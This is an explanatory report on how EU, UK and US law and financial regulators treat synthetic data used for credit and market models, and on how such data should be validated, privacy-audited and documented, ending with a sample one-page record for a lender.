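The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its guidance page *Synthetic Data* that whether synthetic data are anonymous depends on whether someone could infer the original personal information from them. The ICO suggests removing outliers or using differential privacy, and accepts that less noise may be enough if the data stay in a secure research environment. It sets no maximum for differential privacy's ε. It also warns that some organizations will find no acceptable balance between usefulness and protection, for example when they need the outliers to detect fraud.

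### Does the answer depend on who holds the data?

Lawyers disagree about whether to test a dataset on its own or in the hands of a particular recipient. The leading EU case arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled the failure, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing company Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could match to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB for not telling people that Deloitte might receive their data.

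In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the regulator's argument that coded data are personal for everyone. The SRB had coded people's comments and sent them to Deloitte. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking other information. The SRB still lost on whether it had met its duty to inform people, because that duty applies when an organization collects the data and depends on whether the organization itself can identify them.

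The comparison with synthetic data is imperfect because a synthetic file has no key that the lender could withhold. The risk comes from what a recipient could infer, for example from a rare value that only one applicant could have contributed.

*When data relate to us*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the judgment requires an objective test based on what "anyone could reasonably do with the information". Under that test, a file that any capable attacker could exploit would be personal data for every recipient, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's finding about Deloitte. In *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview for the synthetic health data research project SYNTHIA, researchers from the assurance company DNV say instead that the same dataset can be anonymous in one organization's hands and personal in another's.

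The EDPB tries to accommodate both methods in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it adopted in July 2026. Under the "contextual approach", an organization considers what each relevant recipient could do. Under the "simplified approach", the organization ignores differences between recipients, which is easier and gives more confidence but can be stricter than the law requires. Either way, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about that person. If the data fail any of these criteria, the organization must investigate further before treating them as anonymous.

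The table applies the contextual approach to the lender's synthetic file.

| What the lender does | Whose ability to identify people matters |
|---|---|
| Keeps the file for its own use | The lender's, including what it could learn by comparing the file with the original applications |
| Gives it to a contractor who follows the lender's instructions | The lender's |
| Gives it to an independent research institute | The institute's, and that of anyone likely to receive the file from the institute |
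| Publishes it | That of anyone who might download it, potentially including investigative journalists and criminals |

The choice between the two approaches therefore matters most when a file goes to a few recipients under tight control. If the lender publishes the file, it has to plan for capable attackers under either approach. Sharing the file can also turn it into personal data. The Court held that this can happen when an organization makes data available to someone who has a realistic way to identify people, and that the data are then indirectly personal for the organization that shared them.

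Several points in the EDPB's draft affect how the lender should use its privacy tests:

- The likelihood of identification has to be insignificant, but it need not be zero.
- It has to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. If one applicant remains identifiable, the lender has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles that part separately. A good average result in a membership test is therefore not enough.
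- A contract that forbids recipients to identify people can supplement technical protection but does not count as a legal prohibition.
- Anonymous data can become personal again as attacks improve, so the lender should repeat its assessment from time to time.

The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in a file, because motives are hard to prove and can change. The DNV researchers, by contrast, count motivation as one of their three factors, alongside opportunity and effort. But the EDPB lets organizations weigh the value of the re-identified data against the cost of obtaining them, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

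Consultation on the draft closed on October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the details may change.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal for an organization that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission said it was taking account of the SRB judgment. But the part about later recipients went further than the Court had.

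Member states removed the new definition from a draft in February 2026. Their agreed negotiating position of October 21 also keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would have added the factors for judging identifiability to the GDPR as a new Article 29a and required the EDPB to issue an opinion on when coding or anonymizing data is effective. The existing definition remains in force because the member states still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

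### What the EU AI Act requires of a credit model

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The fund's market-risk model is not on the high-risk list.

Article 10 sets the same rules for real and synthetic data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the lender will use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must record where the data came from, state what they assume the data measure, and look for gaps and for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

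Synthetic data can reproduce its source perfectly and still fail to comply with the law. Suppose 5 percent of the lender's past applicants were over 60, but a third of its applicants in a new region will be. Synthetic data that keeps the 5 percent share would underrepresent older applicants in that region. The lender could generate more of them, but it would still need evidence that they resemble real ones.

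The AI Act's rules on correcting bias mention synthetic data by name. To check whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity, another of the GDPR's special categories. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act, allows developers to use such data only under strict conditions. One is that they cannot find and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". They also have to record why other data would not have worked, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

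Article 10 already contained a similar condition, but it covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new article extends the permission to organizations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require them to look for bias.

This condition is awkward in practice because an organization may need real sensitive data to find out whether synthetic data would work. As explained earlier, a file that assigns ethnicity from census figures can hide a real gap in approvals. The test is whether synthetic data would be *effective*, so a lender should not have to rely on a file with this known weakness. The lender would have a stronger case if it had documented the problem using comparable data where ethnicity was known.

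The same 2026 regulation delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to credit scoring and the other uses on the high-risk list, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to its recitals, Article 4a should apply early so that developers can prepare. A lender can therefore already use sensitive data to correct bias, subject to the conditions, but does not yet have to meet Article 10's standards.

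Systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. A lender that launches a credit model before December 2027 could therefore keep using it after that without meeting Article 10.

### Model risk rules for banks

Bank supervisors focus on whether a model works, and their rules apply to more types of model than the AI Act's high-risk requirements do. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models. The regulator expects training data to suit the model's purpose and to represent the customers or assets concerned. Banks must also justify any proxies for representative data and have their models independently validated. Synthetic defaulters added because real ones are scarce would probably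 count as proxies. The FCA's expert group has made non-binding recommendations specifically about synthetic data.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 15-year-old guidance on model risk. The new document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention synthetic data. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and creates no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

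The guidance excludes generative AI, which it does not define, but covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults is therefore covered even if the bank trained it on synthetic data, but the generator that produced the data may not be. A Gaussian copula is a traditional statistical model, while a GAN or diffusion model could count as generative AI. Two banks that generate synthetic loan applicants for the same purpose could face different expectations because they used different types of generator. The agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover.

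Three of its principles matter particularly for synthetic data. Banks should compare a model's output with real-world outcomes, so a good score on synthetic borrowers is not enough. They should consider the risk of several models relying on the same data or assumptions, which arises when one generator supplies many teams. They should also examine vendor products, including data, even when the vendor keeps its methods secret. A bank that buys a synthetic dataset should therefore ask how the vendor made it and monitor how well the resulting models perform.

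The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the same announcement, it withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The EU's capital rules require banks that use their own models to set capital for credit risk to base their estimates on historical experience and empirical evidence, not on judgment alone. A thousand synthetic defaults generated from 50 real ones add no historical experience, although a bank could use them to explore how its model behaves.

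### Discrimination and consumer protection

Discrimination laws apply to how a lender treats real applicants, so using synthetic training data is no defense. The main US and UK laws do not mention synthetic data. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a lending rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the lender can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a generator amplifies a gap in approvals and the lender's model reproduces the larger gap, the lender has to justify it.

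The ICO's guidance comes closest to a rule on this point. It states that organizations must assess and mitigate any bias in synthetic data they use to make decisions with legal or health consequences for people.

US federal policy has moved away from claims based on unequal effects. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give such cases less priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such claims from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But the Act also prohibits treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows claims based on unequal effects.

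The ban on different treatment could complicate efforts to make synthetic data fairer. Suppose a lender changes 400 refusals in group B to approvals and leaves group A's records alone. The training data then depend on a protected characteristic, even if the final model is not given it. It is unclear whether a court would consider this unlawful treatment of later applicants from group A. A lender takes less legal risk by applying the same correction to everyone with similar finances.

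Regulation B has a rule on age that could exclude purely synthetic training data. A scoring system can use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Among other conditions, its data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period. Synthetic applicants never applied for credit, though a lender could argue that its generator learned from people who did. It could not make that argument for a generator built from rules. The lender's case would be stronger if it also fitted or recalibrated the model on real applications.

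Under UK law, financial firms may take age into account when they assess risk, but only on the basis of relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. A lender using synthetic data would have to show that its generator meets that standard, most naturally by comparing the data with real repayments by age.

A US lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant the specific reasons or say how to obtain them, and those reasons must be the factors the model actually used. Synthetic training data can make those factors harder to defend. If the generator invented a link between postcode and default, the lender might accurately give "location" as the reason for a refusal even though the link doesn't exist among real borrowers.

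The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their finances. Lenders can still train models on synthetic data, but they should not fill in a real applicant's missing income with a generated value and treat it as fact.

### A national guide on synthetic data

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published its *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* in July 2024. The guide sets out five steps: understand the source data, prepare them, generate the synthetic data, assess the risk of re-identification, and manage the risk that remains. Preparation includes removing names and other direct identifiers, keeping only the columns the task needs, and dealing with outliers before the generator can learn them. For the last step, the Commission recommends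 technical controls, contracts with recipients, and limits on access to both the generator and the data.

The non-binding guide gives engineers a procedure to follow, whereas EU law mainly sets a test that the result must pass. A European lender could use the same five steps to gather its evidence. It would still have to show that the remaining likelihood of identification was insignificant for every applicant, and the contracts would count for less than technical protection.

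## How should synthetic data be validated and disclosed?

The law mostly sets goals for a lender's data and models, and leaves the lender to choose the tests and keep the records. The most developed proposal for finance is the August 2025 report of the FCA's expert group, whose members came from banks, universities, regulators and technology companies. The report is neither regulatory guidance nor the FCA's own view, as the group says in a disclaimer, but the trade publication QA Financial attributed it to the FCA in the headline *FCA sets out governance blueprint as banks embrace synthetic data*.

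### The expert group's proposal

*Exploring Synthetic Data Validation* (Marshall, Markham and colleagues, 2023) reports on a roundtable that the FCA, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute held in March 2023. It describes validation as a critical barrier to using synthetic data in finance. Participants wanted anyone documenting a use of synthetic data to explain at least how they measured utility, what fidelity they considered, what they gave up for privacy and which biases might remain.

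The expert group's first report, in March 2024, covered six uses of synthetic data, including fraud detection and credit scoring. The second covered governance. In a 2022 consultation, 31 percent of respondents had said that the FCA should produce guidelines, standards or a governance framework. The group disbanded after the second report, so nobody is responsible for updating it. Its members included an employee of MostlyAI, which sells synthetic data software and gains if more firms adopt it, although the report says that some projects will not benefit from synthetic data.

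The report starts from nine principles, which the group took from existing rules on model risk and AI ethics: accountability, safety, transparency, explainability, security and privacy, fairness, agency (staff can question and contest a model's output), suitability (the project meets a genuine need), and continuous monitoring. The report's specific checks are more useful to the lender, because the principles are too general for judging whether a particular file is good enough.

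Before generating synthetic data, the lender would audit its real applications for bias. It would check whether the records represent the people it will lend to, whether its collection method skewed the sample, and which ordinary columns, such as postcode, act as proxies for race or sex. It would then decide whether to keep or reduce each bias and whether to add any on purpose, for example by including extra cases of fraud, and record its reasons.

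The project would also pass through stage gates, where work stops until it meets conditions set in advance. Before testing begins, the lender confirms that the generation method suits the purpose and includes the intended privacy and fairness measures. Before production, it confirms that the synthetic data improves the model without creating new risks, and that the internal reviews are complete. The group recommends thresholds for fairness, accuracy and security at these gates but does not suggest any numbers.

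To measure quality, the group prefers train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR) to comparing columns and correlations. It considers those comparisons an easy way to catch basic mistakes. It warns that TSTR can mislead if the real test data are biased or incomplete. It also suggests checking which columns a model relies on. Members had seen models trained on synthetic data rely heavily on a few columns. If the lender's real-data model uses a dozen columns and its synthetic-data model uses little besides debt, the generator has probably lost the other relationships.

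For privacy, the group recommends combining simulated attacks with other measures, because no single metric works everywhere. One such measure is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of identifying details to appear in at least k records. It was designed for real records and can fail on synthetic ones. If the lender groups ages and debts into bands, the nine similar veterinarians from the earlier example fall into the same group and pass a test with k = 5, even though their similarity may point to a real applicant. The group also loosely describes differential privacy as introducing noise into the dataset, but adding noise does not by itself provide the formal guarantee.

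Finally, the group lists four things to record with every synthetic dataset:

- its original purpose, with any assumptions
- the people responsible for each part of the work, and the owners of the generator, the data and the model that uses them
- the methods, including any changes to the data and the reasons for them
- the known limitations, such as columns left out

This list omits test results, although the report recommends recording them elsewhere. It also omits the amount of data generated from each real record, which readers need to judge how certain an estimate is.

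The FCA published *AI in financial services*, a page of good and poor practices, on October 19, 2026. It focuses on customer treatment, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The summary's key points do not mention synthetic data, but a lender still has to decide who is accountable for a model trained on it. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers expect the regulator to act on failings it detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. These findings concern AI in general, so they do not show how well firms manage synthetic data.

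### Testing the generator as well as the file

A generator involves chance, so one good file does not guarantee that the next will be good. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), a framework for privacy audits, treats the generator as a random procedure M that turns the training records into a synthetic file:

Y = M(D_train)

Suppose the lender's generator puts a value that identifies one applicant into 10 percent of its files. Checking one file would miss the problem 90 percent of the time. If the lender releases a new file every month, the chance that at least one of the first twelve contains the value is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. Generating and checking 100 files before the first release would almost certainly reveal the problem.

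Some of the variation comes from training. CTGAN's estimates of mean age, for example, differed greatly from one trained generator to the next. The lender therefore has to train the generator several times as well as draw several files from it. If the results vary widely, a good score for one file may be luck.

The file that people will use should be tested even if the generator has been, because someone may filter the file's rows, join it to another table or send the wrong version. Participants in the 2023 roundtable also concluded that mathematical guarantees need to be backed by checks on the finished data. The risk of faulty software is a better reason for these checks than one of the participants' arguments, that a generator running forever would eventually copy a real record by chance. A copy that arises purely by chance reveals nothing about the person, because the generator would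 have been just as likely to produce it without their record.

Another participant compared these checks to crash tests, which they said reassure buyers more than a mathematical proof that a car is safe. That may be true of buyers and executives, but privacy audits cover only known attacks, just as crash tests cover only certain kinds of crash.

### Why thresholds depend on the use

Roundtable participants noted that no industry standard specifies how closely a model trained on synthetic data must match one trained on real data. A single standard would not make sense, because an error that is harmless in one use can be harmful in another. For example, a contractor who only wants to check that new software can load loan applications needs a file with the right columns and formats, but the file does not have to reproduce the link between debt and default.

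For a lending model, the lender can calculate a threshold from its costs. Suppose it makes 10,000 loans a year, loses $8,000 on each default, and would save $100,000 a year by developing its model on synthetic data. The savings cover the extra defaults as long as the default rate rises by no more than

100,000 / (10,000 × 8,000) = 0.125 percentage points

A model is worth using if it raises the default rate from 5.0 to 5.1 percent, but not if it raises the rate to 5.2 percent.

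The lender also needs enough real data to detect a difference that small. It knows the outcomes only for the roughly 1,120 of its 2,000 holdout applicants who received loans. Suppose the real-data model and the synthetic-data model would each approve 1,000 of these borrowers, with 950 in common, and about 10 percent of the borrowers they disagree on defaulted. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of 0.3 percentage points between the two default rates, more than twice the threshold. The lender would either need many more real loans to confirm that the synthetic data is good enough, or it could use synthetic data for early development and fit the final model to real applications.

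Privacy thresholds also depend on the use. A file that covers only people who defaulted needs a stricter limit than one that covers most adults in a town. Marshall and colleagues suggest that internal research may need weaker guarantees than data shared outside the organization, and they advise including only the columns that a use requires. The lender might therefore give the software contractor a crude file without realistic links between columns, and give its own analysts a more accurate one under tighter control. Giving the contractor the more accurate file would expose applicants to unnecessary risk.

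### Matching checks to failures

No single check would expose every failure. The table lists the main failures, a suitable check for each, and what that check can miss.

| Failure | Check that would expose it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The source records are biased | Audit the real records before generating data | People who never applied, and how refused applicants would have repaid |
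| The generator widens a gap between groups | Compare each group's size and outcomes in real and synthetic data | Gaps that were already in the real records, and groups nobody thought to compare |
| The source omits failed companies or crises | Compare its dates and companies with an outside list | Conditions that have never occurred |
| Extreme losses are too small | Compare expected shortfall with real data over a day, a week and a month | Errors hidden by the small number of extreme real days |
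| The generator loses a pattern that a strategy depends on | Retrain the generator on its own output | Patterns that the first generator had already lost |
| Simulated prices react wrongly to trades | Replay the fund's past large trades | Trades larger than any the fund has made |
| An estimate looks too certain | Count the real records behind it, and compare separately trained generators | Errors that all the generators share |
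| Synthetic training data makes forecasts worse | Use TSTR on real data from a later period | Changes after that period, and errors in small groups |
| Synthetic test data gives a model the wrong score | Score the same model on real cases | Cases whose real outcomes nobody knows |
| A backtest contains information from the future | Compare the generator's training dates with the test dates | Pretrained generators whose developers keep those dates secret |
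| The generator has memorized people's records | Run several membership attacks, some of them on unusual people | Attacks that nobody has tried |

The table leaves out the distance test (DCR), which is useful only as a quick first check.

The expert group recommends some version of most of the checks that matter to the lender, but its report is much less useful to the fund. The report mentions stress testing as a use of synthetic data but does not explain how to check extreme losses or the way simulated prices react to trades. It also does not discuss false precision. A generator with thin tails could still mislead a fund that followed the report closely.

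The source audit and the comparison of dates do not need a generator, so they belong before the first gate. If they show that the lender's records cover only one calm year, the lender can stop before paying for simulated privacy attacks.

The group also advises developers to refine the generator using feedback from test results, which can make the results look better than they are. Suppose the lender tries 20 equally good versions of its generator, and each version's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.015 AUC. The highest score will be about 0.028 too high, even if the tests are otherwise perfect. The group recommends having a way to tell real improvements from overfitting. The simplest is to set aside some real applications that the lender uses only once, after choosing the generator.

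### Other standards and frameworks

Machine learning already has two popular documentation formats. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. Papers have cited each format more than 2,000 times, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025).

A synthetic dataset needs both because a model generates it and its quality also depends on an earlier dataset. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), datasheets record when and how the data was collected, whether the people in it consented and whether it identifies groups by race or gender. If the lender completed a datasheet only for its synthetic file, it could truthfully give the date software created the file and state that it contains no real people, but it would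 leave out the useful information, which concerns the original applicants.

*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes a Fairness Card for generative models. The card requires enough detail for an independent group to repeat the fairness test, but it does not impose one definition of fairness. Even if the data are secret, developers have to disclose how they ran the test, where the data came from, who can use them, and how uncertain the results are for each subgroup. The subgroup uncertainty would be valuable to the lender, because its estimate for self-employed applicants over 60 might rest on only a few records.

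Health researchers have not reached agreement either. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a European white paper by Tsekeridou, Fernández Pérez and colleagues (2025), lists benchmarking standards and legal governance among the unresolved problems and recommends shared benchmarks and test environments.

For *What Are the Useful Characteristics of Synthetic Data?*, Frayling, Pattinson and Oliver (2026) interviewed 19 potential users about their needs. All were researchers who work with confidential health or government records, and 18 had some experience with synthetic data. The interviewees saw benefits in planning research, teaching and collaboration, but a lack of information about what synthetic datasets were good for had reduced confidence in them. The study proposes describing each dataset by its relationship to the real data and by its intended use, because existing descriptions focus mainly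 on statistical fidelity. A lender that uses synthetic data to decide who gets a loan needs stronger evidence than someone who practices on a synthetic file before applying for the real one.

No formal standard yet sets a threshold that the lender's synthetic data must meet. In 2023, a working group at the engineering association IEEE planned to write a paper on good practice and then turn it into the first complete standard for generating synthetic data. IEEE's *Toward Practical Anonymity* (2025), a white paper on privacy metrics and governance, cites the lack of a universal standard in its summary as one reason why it is hard to say when synthetic data are anonymous.

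The international bodies ISO and IEC registered a project called *Overview of synthetic data in the context of AI systems* in May 2023, and a ballot on a committee draft opened on February 16, 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. The overview will be a technical report, which provides information but does not set requirements. It could give lenders and vendors a common vocabulary, but they would still have to agree on tests and thresholds in their contracts.

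### A one-page record for the lender

The following record combines the expert group's four items with the results a user would need. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owners | Develop default models while fewer staff see real applications. The credit risk team owns the file, and a separate validation team checks it. |
| Source and period | 10,000 applications from January 2019 to December 2023, with 8,000 for training and 2,000 held out at random |
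| Generator | TabSyn with default settings. The team trained it five times and picked one version at random. |
| Amount generated | 8,000 synthetic applications, or one per training record. Multiply standard errors by at least 1.4. |
| Bias decisions | Approval rates for groups A and B are 60% and 40% in the source, and 59% and 37% in this file. The team made no correction. Repayment is blank for refused applicants. |
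| Tests on real data | On 1,200 loans from 2024, AUC was 0.71 after training on this file and 0.74 after training on real data. The two models predicted default rates of 5.1% and 5.6%. The actual rate was 6.0%. |
| Privacy audit | The best of 13 attacks found 3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In separate attacks on ten unusual applicants, the highest AUC was 0.68. The lender treats the file as personal data. |
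| Permitted uses | Choosing columns and writing code for default models; testing internal software |
| Excluded uses | Final fitting or approval of a model; fairness tests; forecasts for groups with fewer than 50 training records; training another generator; release outside the lender |
| Expiry date | March 31, 2027, or sooner if the real default rate falls below 4% or rises above 8% |

The bias entries show that the generator widened the approval gap from 20 to 22 percentage points, which is one reason to exclude fairness tests. The default rates help separate two sources of error. Using synthetic data lowered the prediction by 0.5 points. The prediction from the model trained on real data was still 0.4 points too low, perhaps because conditions changed after 2023 or because of chance, since the standard error of the actual rate is about 0.7 points. Without the real-data comparison, a reader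 might blame the generator for the whole error.

The file has an expiry date because it describes applicants from 2019 to 2023, no matter how recently it was generated. The expert group similarly suggests time limits in agreements about who may use synthetic data. A change in the real default rate is a better warning that the file is out of date than a fixed date is, so the record includes both.

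The record gives a minimum group size instead of listing the smallest groups, because disclosing that the training data included one borrower over 80 with a business loan could identify that person.

The fund's record would need to state whether the source data included delisted companies, which crises the data covered, and the last date in the generator's training data. It would also need to report expected shortfall for both the real and synthetic data over several holding periods. If the simulated prices do not respond to trades, the record should list strategies that trade large amounts as an excluded use. A privacy audit would be unnecessary for the fund's portfolio returns.

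### Would anyone use the record?

Nobody appears to have counted how many banks or funds disclose their use of synthetic data. There is more evidence from research, but it is less direct. A 2024 study of many model cards found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). Cetingoz and Lehalle found that only five of 15 papers on market generators tested outside the training sample, which suggests that many papers have no out-of-sample results to disclose.

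A proper count would require a checklist. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a health-focused review of 134 publications, recorded 18 items for each, including the evaluation method and whether the dataset and source code were public. Regulators could collect similar information from banks by adding a few questions to an existing survey.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* cites studies that found such documents inconsistent, incomplete, and without a clear purpose or incentive for the organization. A lender could fill in its record and then ignore it. The validation team could prevent this at the stage gates by refusing to pass a file until someone outside the team that made it has reproduced at least one of the main results. If the record lists an AUC of 0.71 and the validators get 0.62, the project would stop.

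A short format also helps. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports that, in evaluations, people extracted information faster from cards than from narrative documents and did better on tasks that used it. Those cards described AI systems, but there is little reason to expect the opposite for synthetic data.

Cost is a fair objection to the tests, but less so to the record. The library of 13 attacks described earlier takes about three minutes per file, but attacks with shadow models are much more expensive. If testing one person requires 1,200 training runs of ten minutes each, the 200 hours of computing would cost $600 at $3 an hour. Testing ten unusual applicants would cost $6,000. That is reasonable before sharing a file about people who defaulted, but wasteful for a crude file used only to check whether software loads. The expert group also recommends software that automatically logs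 where data came from and how they changed, which would save staff time and prevent some mistakes.

Companies may also worry that the record will expose trade secrets, though the synthetic file can reveal more. If the file accurately reproduces the lender's approvals and refusals, a competitor could train a model on it and learn roughly whom the lender accepts. The expert group warns about such reverse engineering. To keep its lending policy secret, the lender would have to remove the decision column or restrict access to the file.

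A vendor can allow an audit without showing its code, because the method in *Phantoms and Disclosures* needs only the training records, a holdout set and the synthetic output. The lender already has the real records if it hired the vendor to generate data from them. If it bought a finished dataset based on another company's customers, it would need an independent auditor whom the vendor trusts with those records.

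The concern that disclosure helps attackers is more serious. An attacker who knows the generator and its settings can build better shadow models, and can learn from an audit which attack was most successful. Secrecy offers only limited protection, but the public does not need every technical setting. The lender could keep the full record for validators and regulators, and publish a version that gives the source period, the type of generator, the test results and the permitted uses.

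Software can enforce some entries even if nobody reads them. *MetaGAI* describes earlier projects that made model documentation machine-readable. If the lender did the same with its record, its software could block access to the file after March 31, 2027, or prevent anyone from using it to train another generator. The software could not detect whether an analyst had used the file to judge the model's fairness, so the validation team would still have to ask.
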